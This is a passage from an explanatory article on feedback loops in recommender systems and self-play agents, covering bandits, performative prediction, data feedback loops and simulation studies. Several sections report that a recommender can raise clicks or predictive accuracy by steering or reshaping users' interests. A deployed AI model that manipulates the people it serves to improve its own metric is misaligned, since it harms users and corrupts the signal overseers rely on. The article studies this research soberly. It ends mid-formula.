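# Feedback loops that narrow behaviour in recommender systems and self-play agents

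## How a system's outputs become its training data

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the data it later receives as input or training material. A recommender system scores items such as songs, products or news stories for a user and shows those with the highest scores. Its developers then train it on the clicks and purchases that follow, so the items it shows affect the examples it later learns from. A self-play agent improves at a game by playing against current or past copies of itself, so the way it plays also affects its later training examples.

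A system that trains on its own outputs violates the usual machine learning assumption that examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which the model does not affect. Its data can then come to cover a smaller and smaller part of the world, such as a handful of artists or chess openings. Whether this happens depends on conditions given in later theorems, and partly on how "smaller" is defined.

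### The loop in a recommender

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the cycle for shoppers and music listeners, in a version simple enough to follow by hand.

1. For each user u and item i at time t, the model computes a score R(u, i, t), an estimate of how relevant the item is to that user.
2. The system ranks the catalogue by score and shows the user the top k items. In the simulation k is 20.
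3. The user picks something and the platform logs the pick. With probability η, the "adoption rate", the pick comes from the list. With probability 1 − η the user ignores the list and chooses among items he or she already knows of.
4. At the end of the month the developers fit the model again on the log, which now includes everything that users picked from the earlier lists. This is retraining.
5. The retrained model computes new scores, and the cycle starts over.

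The log can record a user's reaction to a recommendation only if the system showed the item to the user, which is called exposure. Suppose a listener would enjoy two songs equally, but one scores 0.51 and the other 0.50. If the list has room for only one, only the higher-scoring song collects plays from it. A month later the model has plenty of evidence about that song and little or none about the other. Some training methods widen the gap. Bayesian personalised ranking, one of the eight methods that Barlacchi and colleagues simulated, learns by contrasting items a user has consumed with items the user has not, so it treats a song the listener never saw like one the listener saw and skipped.

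A recommender's outputs can shape its training data even if nobody's taste changes. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five ways an automated decision can feed back into the system that made it. It can change the person, as when the articles a reader is shown shift their political opinions. It can change what the system measures about a person whose interests stay the same, since the time a viewer spends on a video depends on which videos the site promoted. It can change who uses the system, as when non-native speakers stop using a voice assistant that misunderstands them, leaving it with recordings from native speakers. It can change the outcome, as when charging a risky borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely. Finally, it can determine which training data the system collects. A lender learns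 about repayment only from applicants who got a loan, much as a music service gets feedback only on the songs it suggested.

If an example enters the training set regardless of the decision, Pagan and colleagues see no feedback through the model. They call this an "open-loop system with memory", which accumulates data without influencing what it collects.

Outsiders can't easily tell how fast the cycle runs on real platforms. In *Human-AI coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have no information about how often companies retrain their recommenders. The records they do get typically show what users chose, but not what the platform had recommended just before.

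### The loop in self-play

In self-play, a copy of the learner takes the user's place. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each available move in each situation. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a general scheme that reduces to four steps for a two-player game.

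1. The program draws an opponent from a store of earlier copies of the policy.
2. The two sides play. At each turn a policy receives an observation and draws a move from its probabilities, and the rules of the game determine the next position and the reward, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.
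4. The program adds a copy of the updated policy to the store and goes back to drawing an opponent.

The simplest variant of self-play, which Zhang and colleagues trace to Arthur Samuel, always uses the agent's latest copy as the opponent. Other variants also use older copies. In one, a parameter δ sets how far back the opponents can come from. At δ = 1 the agent plays only its newest copy, and at δ = 0 it may play any copy from its whole history with equal probability. The choice matters in games with cycles, such as rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that beats its newest copy may not beat older ones.

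In both loops, the learner's own choices determine what data it gets. A song outside the top 20 gets no plays from the list, and a chess opening the policy has stopped playing generates no new games. If the agent dropped the opening after a few unlucky losses, later games will not correct the mistake while the probability of playing that opening stays near zero.

Users of a recommender system have their own tastes. They search for things, take tips from friends and ignore the recommended list, and each of these choices adds information to the log that the model did not select. The recommendations can also change the users. A self-play loop may have no such outside source of information. Zhang and colleagues describe traditional self-play as improvement "without external input", and in that case the agent generates all the training data except the rules and the reward. Developers can choose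 how closed the loop is, and some start self-play from a model already trained on other data. An advantage of the closed loop is that a win is unambiguous, whereas a click may mean interest or boredom, or may be accidental.

### "Filter bubble" and "auto-induced distributional shift"

The phrase "filter bubble" comes from the internet activist Eli Pariser, who published a book of that name in May 2011. In an interview for The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined it as "the personal universe of information that you live in online". He had come across a Google blog post announcing personalised search for everyone, so he and a friend ran the same search and got almost entirely different results.

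*Cause for Concern*, a passage from Pariser's book reprinted in the magazine Outlook Business, describes the recommender loop in everyday language, as "prediction engines" that extrapolate from what a person has done and keep refining their predictions of what the person will want next. Pariser held that the bubble was new in three ways: each person is alone in it, cannot see it, and did not choose to enter it. He likened it to a centrifugal force that pulls people apart. A recommender that led everybody to the same ten songs would instead bring people closer together in what they listen to, but writers complain of narrowing in both cases.

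*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system itself causes. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, the distribution has shifted, but the predictor did not cause the change. A recommender, however, can cause a shift by influencing its users. If its developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks, its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its users become easier to predict.

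Krueger and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a system's users can change. First, the mix of users can change. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may keep readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Second, what a given user responds to can change. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that seeing a fake news story makes it seem more accurate afterwards. They also insist that such shifts are not bad in themselves. For example, a device that warns drivers of collisions is meant to change the accident figures.

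The term has since entered surveys of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) treat it as one of two challenges that distribution shift raises. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an unwanted goal once conditions differ from those in training. They define the term more narrowly than Krueger and colleagues, saying that the system alters the data "in pursuit of reward". For Krueger and colleagues, the system only has to cause the change, and whether training gives it an incentive to do so is a separate question. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), the shift can deepen over several rounds of training on the altered data. None of these definitions mentions variety, so they can also cover a recommender that shifts its own data by introducing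 users to new genres.

### What "narrow" can mean

"Narrowing" can mean four things. One person's consumption can become less varied, which is a fall in individual diversity. Consumption across all users can fall on fewer items, which is a rise in collective concentration. Users can become more alike in what they consume, which is homogenisation. A self-play policy can also cover few strategies or few situations. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) sorted 144 articles for *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and found the terminology so fragmented that they drew up a new one. They classify outcomes by level, and "diversity" appears at three levels: the variety of what a person consumes, of the people who consume an item, and of consumption in the system as a whole.

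Three measures do most of the work.

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread over the available options. If pᵢ is the share of option i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is 0 when one option has the entire share and 2 when four options have equal shares.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes, can measure how unevenly consumption is spread across items. For n items with consumption x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄, it is Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), the average difference between pairs of items divided by twice the mean. It is 0 when all items are consumed equally and, in a large catalogue, approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all consumption. With four items it cannot exceed 0.75.

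The Jaccard index of two users is the number of items that both have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed.

An invented case with three listeners, four songs and four plays each shows how these come apart.

| | January plays of P, Q, R, S | Entropy (bits) | June plays of P, Q, R, S | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1.50 |
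| Ben | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1.00 | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 1.50 |
| Cora | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 0.81 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1.50 |
| All three | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2.00 | 2, 6, 3, 1 | 1.73 |

Each listener went from two songs to three, and each one's entropy rose. They also grew more alike. In January Ann and Ben had one song in common out of three, as did Ben and Cora, while Ann and Cora had none, so the average Jaccard index was 0.22. By June Ann and Ben had identical sets, and each shared two songs out of four with Cora, which raised the average to 0.67. The totals in the bottom row became less equal. Their Gini coefficient was 0 in January. In June the six gaps between 1, 2, 3 and 6 add up to 16, and the formula counts each gap twice, so the coefficient is 32 divided by 2 × 16 × 3, or 0.33. Individual diversity, homogenisation and collective concentration therefore all increased. These figures don't show that a recommender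 caused the changes, because they would look the same if song Q had won a talent show in the spring.

Even a single measure can mislead readers who do not know which items it covers. For individual users, Barlacchi and colleagues compute the Gini coefficient over only the items the user has consumed. On that definition, Ann and Cora count as more diverse because their coefficients fall from 0.25 to 0.17, but Ben counts as less diverse because his rises from 0 to 0.17, although he added a song. The average over the three listeners stays the same. If the coefficient is computed over all four songs, it falls for everyone, including Ben (from 0.50 to 0.38).

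Measuring concentration raises a similar problem. An earlier paper, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), counts both the purchases of an item and the number of distinct people who bought it. Song Q's six plays in June came from three listeners. Six plays by one listener would give the same total but a smaller audience.

For a self-play agent, entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices across moves. In a given position, a policy that always makes the same move has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that picks evenly among four moves has an entropy of 2 bits. Low entropy is not a defect in a position where one move forces a win. High entropy does not guarantee breadth either, because an agent can vary its moves in the positions it knows and still never reach most of the others. The range of positions it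 reaches therefore has to be measured separately.

### Exploration and bias

A learner can widen its own sample by exploring, which means choosing some options it does not rate highest in order to learn about them. Pariser said in his interview that a conservative film recommender prefers a film the viewer will rate four stars to one with an even chance of five stars or one. For a single evening this is the better choice, since the gamble averages three stars. But suppose the viewer's reaction shows how they will rate all films of that kind. Half the time the system has then found a steady supply of five-star films, and otherwise it goes back to four-star films, so later evenings average 4.5 stars. On average, the gamble loses one star on the first evening and gains half a star on each later one, so it makes up the loss after two more evenings.

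A "temperature" τ often sets the amount of exploration. The chance of choosing option i is proportional to e^(Vᵢ/τ), where Vᵢ is its estimated value. With two options worth 1 and 0, the better one gets 98% of the choices at τ = 0.25, 73% at τ = 1 and 56% at τ = 4. Barlacchi and colleagues use this formula for the choices their simulated users make without the recommender, and fit τ to how readily each real user tried new items.

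"Biased" here means departing from a stated reference distribution. Relative to an even spread over the four songs, the January totals in the table show no bias and the June totals lean towards Q. The table can't show whether the June totals are biased relative to what the three would have played that month without a recommender, because that would require a comparison group. Bias is also separate from narrowing. If the June totals of P and Q were swapped, the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.33, but the totals would lean towards P instead.

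In self-play, the training games should usually be compared with the opponents and positions the agent will meet after training. A policy that has only played copies of itself may be perfectly suited to those games but badly prepared for other opponents.

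## Mathematical models of the recommendation loop

Researchers have modelled three ways a recommendation loop can narrow. The system can stop collecting data about an item, change what users like through its recommendations, or give only the most likely answer. In other models, retraining stabilises or even reveals the real quality of items. Each result depends on an assumption about the users or the data, and differences between these assumptions explain much of the apparent conflict between the results.

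### Missing data

Suppose users click on two items, A and B, equally often, 10% of the time each is shown. The system shows each one ten times. By luck A gets two clicks and B gets none, so the system estimates a click rate of 20% for A and 0% for B. From then on it always shows the item with the higher estimate. A's estimate drifts down towards 10% but can never reach 0%, because A already has two clicks. The system therefore never shows B again, and B's estimate stays at 0%.

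Such starts are common. An item with a 10% click rate has a 35% chance of getting no clicks in ten displays. If two such items get ten trial displays each, the chance that exactly one of them gets no clicks is 45%. With 50 trial displays each, that chance falls to about 1%.

The platform cannot detect the mistake from its overall click rate. A and B are equally good, so showing only A earns as many clicks as showing both, even though A now gets all the exposure. If B's true rate were 15%, the platform would lose about five clicks per hundred displays and still have no data to reveal the loss.

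Exploration corrects the estimate. Suppose the system picks between A and B at random on 10% of the next 1,000 displays and shows A on the rest because A's estimate stays higher. B gets about 50 of the 100 random displays and about five clicks. Its estimate rises to 5 in 60, or about 8%, while A's falls to about 10%. A short lucky run of clicks can now raise B's estimate above A's, after which the system shows B by default.

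The general form of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a reward only for the one it picked. The "greedy" algorithm always picks the option with the highest estimated reward. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) notes that the chance of an option's initial trials all giving zero reward falls exponentially with the number of those trials. But the algorithm can also stop picking an option whose early rewards were low but not all zero. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes an exercise to prove that, if the average rewards of two options differ by Δ, the probability that the greedy algorithm never picks one of them again after the initial trials is at least of the order of Δ.

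Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when greedy can get stuck. Suppose the true click rates are 10% for A and 15% for B, and the system shows only A. The data would look the same if B's rate were 5%, in which case A would be the right choice. They call this alternative a decoy. Knowing that the two rates add up to 25%, for example, would rule it out, because A's rate of 10% would then imply 15% for B. If the developers' prior knowledge does not rule out every decoy, greedy can stay on the wrong item forever, with a probability that is above zero but possibly very small. If it rules them all out, greedy's total loss compared with always showing the best item grows only logarithmically with time.

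Real recommenders serve many different users, which can help because a system that never shows B to one listener may learn about it by showing it to another. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy algorithm succeeds if the users are varied enough and the reward is a linear function of their characteristics. If the system can assume only that similar cases have similar rewards, the greedy algorithm fails in almost all instances. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), earlier work proved that the failures persist even when the choosers are modestly optimistic about options they have rarely tried.

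Success in this literature means a high total reward, which a system can earn with very little variety. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that greedy algorithms beat more exploratory ones when many options are nearly as good as the best, because they quickly settle on one of those options. A music catalogue may well hold hundreds of songs that a listener would enjoy about equally. A greedy recommender would then do well on clicks while never recommending most of them.

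All these failures depend on the system learning about an item only by showing it. If the system also got data on reactions to B from another source, the effect of early bad luck would not last.

### Changing tastes

Users' tastes stay fixed in the two-item example. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study what happens when showing an item changes the user's interest in it. They write μₜ(a) for the user's interest in item a at step t, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. They measure the overall change since the start by the distance ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all items.

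Interest is weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, this distance becomes arbitrarily large, though it may fall back each time. It is strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance eventually exceeds any given bound and stays above it.

The two main theorems concern a single item that the system shows repeatedly. Theorem 1 establishes weak degeneracy if there is a level of interest such that the next display always has a chance of raising interest when it is at or above that level, and of lowering it when it is at or below that level. A continuity condition rules out sudden jumps in these chances. Theorem 2 establishes strong degeneracy under two more conditions. The first is that no single display changes interest by more than a fixed amount. The second is that interest rises on average by at least some minimum per display once it is high enough, and falls on average by at least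 that minimum once it is low enough.

Theorem 1 is too general to be evidence of a harmful loop. An interest that moves up or down one step with each toss of a fair coin satisfies it, because such a random walk eventually passes any limit, although nothing reinforces it. Theorem 2 does require reinforcement, and its result depends on that assumption, which does not hold for people who tire of a song after hearing it every day.

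A version without chance makes the dividing line clear. Let interest in one item follow

μ(t+1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b,

where k measures how strongly interest feeds its own growth and b is a constant drift. For k other than 0, the solution is μ(t) = (μ(0) + b/k)(1 + k)ᵗ − b/k. The level −b/k is an equilibrium, and each display multiplies the distance from it by 1 + k. For k above 0 the distance explodes, unless interest starts exactly at the equilibrium. For k between −2 and 0 it shrinks to nothing. Below −2, interest swings from one side of the equilibrium to the other, further each time.

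Two hypothetical listeners have interests of 1.1 and 0.9 in a genre, and the equilibrium is 1. If k is 0.1, their interests reach 12.7 and −10.7 after fifty displays, so a small difference has grown into strong liking and strong dislike. If k is −0.1, both end up within 0.001 of the equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues do not estimate k for real people, and they acknowledge that a study of real users would need a proxy for interest, which nobody can observe directly.

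Their simulation has one user and 100 items. At each of 5,000 steps the system shows five items, and the user clicks on each with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click changes interest in the item by a step s, and the absence of a click changes it by −s. Every item has its own s, somewhere between −0.01 and 0.01. Five algorithms choose what to show:

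- Random picks five items at random.
- Oracle knows the user's current interests and shows the top five.
- Optimal Oracle knows the steps and shows the five items with the largest s.
- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to an item's observed click rate that is larger the less often the item has appeared. It shows every new item once before repeating any.
- Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item, given the clicks so far, and shows the five highest draws.

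Averaged over 30 runs, the user's interests changed fastest under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. Under every algorithm except Random, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most reinforced items. Part of the ranking follows from how often each algorithm shows the same items. Interest in an item that appears on every list can change by up to 50 units in 5,000 steps, but Random shows each item only about 250 times, so interest in it can change by at most 2.5. Optimal Oracle also gets the most clicks in the long run, so in this model a system can get more clicks by changing the user's interests.

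As Jiang and colleagues describe this simulation, Theorem 2 covers only the items with a positive s, although they state that it makes interest in every item diverge. About half the items have a negative s. For these, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, which keeps pulling interest back towards 0. The click-seeking algorithms settle on items with a positive s, so the narrowing itself does not depend on the mistake.

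Adding a little random noise to Oracle's scores made interests degenerate faster than adding none, but larger amounts slowed degeneration again. Without noise, Oracle keeps showing the items that the user happened to like best at the start, and the user's interest in some of those changes only in small steps. Noise brings other items onto the list, including some that reinforce themselves faster, and Oracle then keeps showing those. Exploration corrects the system's estimates in the two-item example, but here it can lead the system to the items that change the user's interests most.

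The size of the catalogue also affects speed. UCB slowed down with a large catalogue because it has to show every item once, which takes 2,000 steps for 10,000 items. Optimal Oracle sped up because a larger catalogue contains more extreme items.

A pool of items that keeps growing can stop degeneracy. If the pool grows in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows any one item, but if growth is slower, it must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. Over 10,000 steps, Random and UCB stopped degenerating even when the pool grew only from 100 items to 600, although UCB's curve still rose slightly. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step, and neither oracle stopped degenerating at any growth rate.

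An "item" in this model can also be a whole category, which weakens the remedy of adding new items. A music service adds songs every day but rarely a new genre, so a growing catalogue does not stop a user's interest in one genre from reinforcing itself. Degeneracy also differs from a loss of variety, since a user whose interest in all 100 items grew steadily at once would count as degenerate.

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so showing one never offsets the effect of showing another. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) studies a model in which a person's tastes move towards content they enjoy and away from content they dislike. Many simple algorithms please the user almost as well as possible in this model, so the harder task is to keep the user's tastes from changing. A recommender can approximately do so under mild conditions on the available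 content, even if it has to learn those tastes first.

### Always choosing the likeliest answer

Narrowing can also occur when the system has plenty of data and nobody's taste changes. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) consider a program that tags photographs. Some people post photos online with the program's tags, and the developers later collect those photos to train the next version.

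Suppose a set of training photos includes female health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors, and nothing in the pictures shows which are which. A program that minimises errors tags them all "nurse" and is right 67% of the time. A program that tags a random two-thirds of them "nurse" is right only 56% of the time, but it preserves the proportions. If the training set starts with 200 nurses and 100 doctors, and the program tags 300 more such photos that are then added to it, the error-minimising rule raises the share labelled "nurse" from 67% to 83%, while the random rule leaves it at 67% on average.

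Fresh human labels limit the damage. In each round, let people tag m new photos and the program tag k more (k is now a number of photos, not a growth rate). Let c be the calibration error, the most by which the program's bias can depart from the bias of the data it trained on. Taori and Hashimoto call this error δ, but Hardt's model, described below, uses that letter for a penalty. They prove that the program's bias never departs from that of the original human labels by more than

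((m + k)/m) × c,

however many rounds take place. The formula follows from a balance between the two sources. Let d be the excess bias of the training data in the long run. Only the program's tags contribute to it. They make up a share k/(m + k) of the new data, and their own excess is at most d + c. So d is at most (d + c) × k/(m + k), which works out at kc/m. Adding c gives the bound for the program itself.

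If people tag one new photo in five, an error of one percentage point can grow to at most five points. If they tag half, it can grow to at most two, and if they tag none, the formula gives no limit. The bound requires c to hold for every mix of labels that the loop might produce and not to grow with the dataset. It also assumes that the program does not influence which photos people take. A recommender does influence which items enter its log, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

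The two researchers ran three experiments. The model labelled 80% of new examples in the main language experiment, and either 80% or 50% in the others.

The first experiment used small images, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied 50%. Accuracy also improved, because the training set had grown tenfold.

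The second experiment used photos of people in activities for which about 70% of the human labels were female. Before any feedback, the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After sixteen rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when it supplied 50%. The loop therefore added five to seven percentage points to the 20-point error from ordinary training. For activities with mostly male labels, "female" predictions fell below 10%. Predictions became more uniform within each activity and differed more between activities.

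In the third experiment, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completed sentences. One version drew words at random from the more likely candidates, and the other used beam search, which looks for the most likely whole continuation. The researchers counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random drawing and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The beam search result exceeded the theoretical bound, which Taori and Hashimoto attribute to the fact that beam search is not guaranteed to be calibrated. Their computed bound also relied on the first model's measured error, which can understate c.

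Toxicity fell during the loop, so not every undesirable trait got worse. About 23% of the original sentences were toxic, compared with 14.5% of the text from the first beam-search model and 11.5% after 13 rounds. The loop widened the gap in toxicity that already existed between the first model and the data.

To test their explanation, the researchers trained the beam-search model for five times as long, so that it overfitted its training data and reproduced the data's proportions better. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8. But the model fitted new text much worse, and 25% of its five-word sequences appeared in its training data, up from 11%.

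### Weak feedback and stable models

Repeated retraining can also lead to a model that no longer changes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses D(θ) to denote the data that arise when a model with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data from the previous model. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already optimal for the data its own use produces.

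Their convergence theorem uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best value. The smoothness L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. (The paper writes β for L, but β stands for the strength of feedback in Hardt's model.) Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εL/γ. If this factor is below 1, the feedback is weak enough for retraining to reach the same stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds shrink an initial difference to at most about a thousandth of its size, so chance differences between early models have little lasting effect.

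Convergence depends mainly on the assumption that feedback is weak. Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges because the factor is 1 or more, or because the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness.

A stable model is not always the best one, as an example adapted from their paper shows. Suppose a model predicts that viewers will click on a video with probability 0.5 + θ, and that the real probability is 0.7 + 0.2θ, because a higher prediction earns the video a better place on the page. The model is stable at θ = 0.25, where it predicts that 75% of viewers will click and 75% do. But θ = 0.33 gives a lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. The model then predicts 83% when only 77% click, but the higher prediction makes viewers' behaviour more uniform and so easier to predict.

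In a survey whose main title is also *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the second way of lowering the error "steering", as opposed to learning. They also compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. The stuck system in the two-item example fits this description because it gets no new data on B, so retraining on the data it now collects gives no reason to change the estimate of 0%. The convergence theorem does not apply to this system, because a loss that never involves B has no curvature with respect to B's estimate.

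Ranked lists can also violate the theorem's assumption that the data changes gradually with the model. On a list with 20 places, a tiny change in score can take an item from full exposure to none. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that decisions based on a threshold make the data respond in jumps, so a stable model may not exist. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 whenever it predicts less, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and predicting 1 forever. If the data responds strongly but gradually, stable models exist, but finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

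Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the system choose at random among several models. They prove that any "no-regret" algorithm, one that in the long run does about as well as the best single model in hindsight, reaches a stable mixture of models. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. But the mixture is optimal only for the data its own models produce, so it too can leave out items users would have liked.

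### Strong feedback and the quality of items

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a paper from July, argues that retraining can bring out the real quality of items even when feedback is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an item, such as the time people spend watching a video, is αf* + βf. Here f* is a "stable signal" that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and f is the model's own score. The number α sets the strength of the signal and β the strength of the feedback. Developers may also add a penalty δ on large scores, a technique called regularisation. Retraining then gives

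f(t+1) = (αf* + βf(t))/(1 + δ).

For two equally good items, the term αf* cancels out of the difference between their scores, so each round multiplies the gap by β/(1 + δ). If the gap starts at 1 and β = 1.2, then without a penalty it grows to about 6.2 after ten rounds. With δ = 0.5, it shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round and is about 0.11 after ten. In general, the scores converge from any starting point only if |β| is less than 1 + δ, so whether early luck grows or fades depends on the developers' choice of δ.

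Exposure can remain unequal even when the gap shrinks. The gap in this example never changes sign, so the item that was ahead at the start still ranks first after ten rounds. On a page with room for one item, that item gets all the exposure whether its lead is 0.11 or 6.2. Hardt's update rule describes averages over unlimited data. With real data, random variation would probably sometimes reverse a lead as small as 0.11.

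A better item can overtake one that starts ahead of it. Suppose αf* is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, and A starts one point ahead. With δ = 0.5, B overtakes A in the third round. Without a penalty, the outcome depends on the size of the head start. If A starts three points ahead, its lead grows to 3.1 after one round and 3.2 after two, and B never catches up.

Developers can also rescale all the scores after each round to keep their overall size fixed. Hardt proves that the scores then converge to the direction of the stable signal for any positive β, unless they start in exactly the opposite direction. He measures the error by the tangent of half the angle between the scores and the signal, and shows that each round multiplies it by at most β/(α + β). If a click depends 90% on the display ranking and 10% on quality, this factor is 0.9, and 22 rounds remove at least nine-tenths of the error. Rescaling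 discards the information in the absolute scores but preserves the ranking by quality.

The order of items by stable signal is guaranteed to survive only if feedback affects all items equally. Hardt also analyses the case in which the strength of feedback, β, differs between items. Each item's score then settles at its stable signal divided by 1 + δ − β, where δ is the penalty. Suppose two videos both have a signal of 1 and a penalty of 0.5, but one gains a lot from a prominent position (β = 1.2) and the other gains less (β = 0.6). Their scores settle at 3.3 and 1.1, so the loop converges but scores one video three times as high as an equally good one.

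### Items that the system never shows

Hardt's update rule also requires common support, which means that every item must keep some chance of appearing in the data, whatever model is in use. His proof relies on this condition because retraining minimises a total error to which each item contributes in proportion to how often it appears. As long as an item appears at all, its frequency does not change which score is best for it. If it never appears, it drops out of the total, and its score has no effect on the error.

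A recommender that never shows low-ranked items violates this condition unless users hear about those items elsewhere and find them themselves.

Suppose the page has room for only one of the two equally good items, and A's score starts at 1 and B's at 0. Let β be 1.2, δ be 0.5 and αf* be 1 for both. Support fails because B is never shown, so the system collects data only on A, whose score rises to 3.1 after ten rounds. The data don't determine B's score. If the model leaves it at 0, the gap is 3.1 rather than 0.11, and it would be just as large if B were the better item. Giving rare displays extra weight in training can't help, because there are no displays of B. Estimating B's score from similar items may work better if B really resembles them.

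Exploration restores common support, but the system still learns slowly about an item it rarely shows. Hardt also analyses training on one example at a time, assuming that the data vary by at least κ in every direction. For two items with separate scores, κ can be no larger than the display share of the item shown less often. That share is 5% with 10% random exploration and zero without exploration. For small training steps, the guaranteed speed of convergence is proportional to κ, so a system that gives B 5% of displays has a tenth of the guaranteed speed of one that shows both items equally often.

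## Simulations of recommenders and their users

A simulation needs rules for the recommender and rules for its users. Researchers can take the recommender from standard software and train it on real purchases or plays. They have to invent the rules for the users, because they have no record of what the same people would have picked from different lists. Either set of rules can cause narrowing, so it matters whether the researchers also ran the simulated users without the recommender.

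### Early simulations with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users whose tastes never change. Each item has a value to each user, who knows part of that value before choosing. In each round, every user picks one item they have not had before, choosing the one with the highest known value after multiplying by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the recommended order. A tenth-place item therefore needs about 6.3 times the known value of the first-place item to be chosen over it. Ten new items arrive each round, and the system mixes them in with its recommendations.

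The simulation compares six ways of ordering items, including by popularity, by friends' choices, by the items' true value to the user, and at random. In one version, users see only new items for 50 rounds, then the platform trains each recommender once and runs it for 50 more. In the other, the platform trains each recommender after ten rounds and retrains it in each of the remaining 90.

Chaney and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop makes users more alike and that more cycles strengthen the effect. Users whose behaviour had become more like that of others also got less value from their choices. Two recommenders could make users equally alike but differ in how they spread consumption over items, so the degree of homogenisation did not determine how concentrated collective consumption was.

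The two versions differ in more than retraining. Users in the repeated version follow recommendations for 90 rounds instead of 50, and their first recommender learns from a fifth of the data. Another setting is relevant to the claim that users became more alike without gaining value. Simulated users know on average 98% of an item's value in advance, so they would nearly always pick something close to the best item without recommendations, and a recommender can add little.

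*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury and colleagues, 2020) is a simulation study. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) cites it as evidence that repeated retraining can give popular items increasing exposure and skew what users consume. A larger simulation also used the study's formula for how users choose as its starting point.

### Two simulated years of shopping and listening

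Barlacchi and colleagues start from real records. Their Amazon data are purchase histories from 2018 to 2020, volunteered by customers in the United States. After filtering, 1,021 users and 1,448 items remain. These "items" appear to be types of product, because the original records contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories and the examples in the results are "coffee" and "electrical outlet". Purchases that concentrate on coffee may therefore still be spread across different brands. The Last.fm data cover the listening of 366 users to 9,254 artists between 2006 and 2008.

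The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first four months of data, tuned them on the fifth and tested them on the sixth. They then simulated 24 months day by day, retraining the recommenders every month. Each simulated user made as many picks each day as the real user had. The researchers set the adoption rate to 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, where 0 means that nobody uses the recommended list. They ran each combination five times.

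Simulated users who ignore the list choose from a personal set of candidates. The items that are most popular with everyone make up 40% of this set, the user's own most frequent choices make up another 40%, and items that the user has never tried make up the rest. Apart from a term that is the same for every item, the appeal of item i to user u is

G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise,

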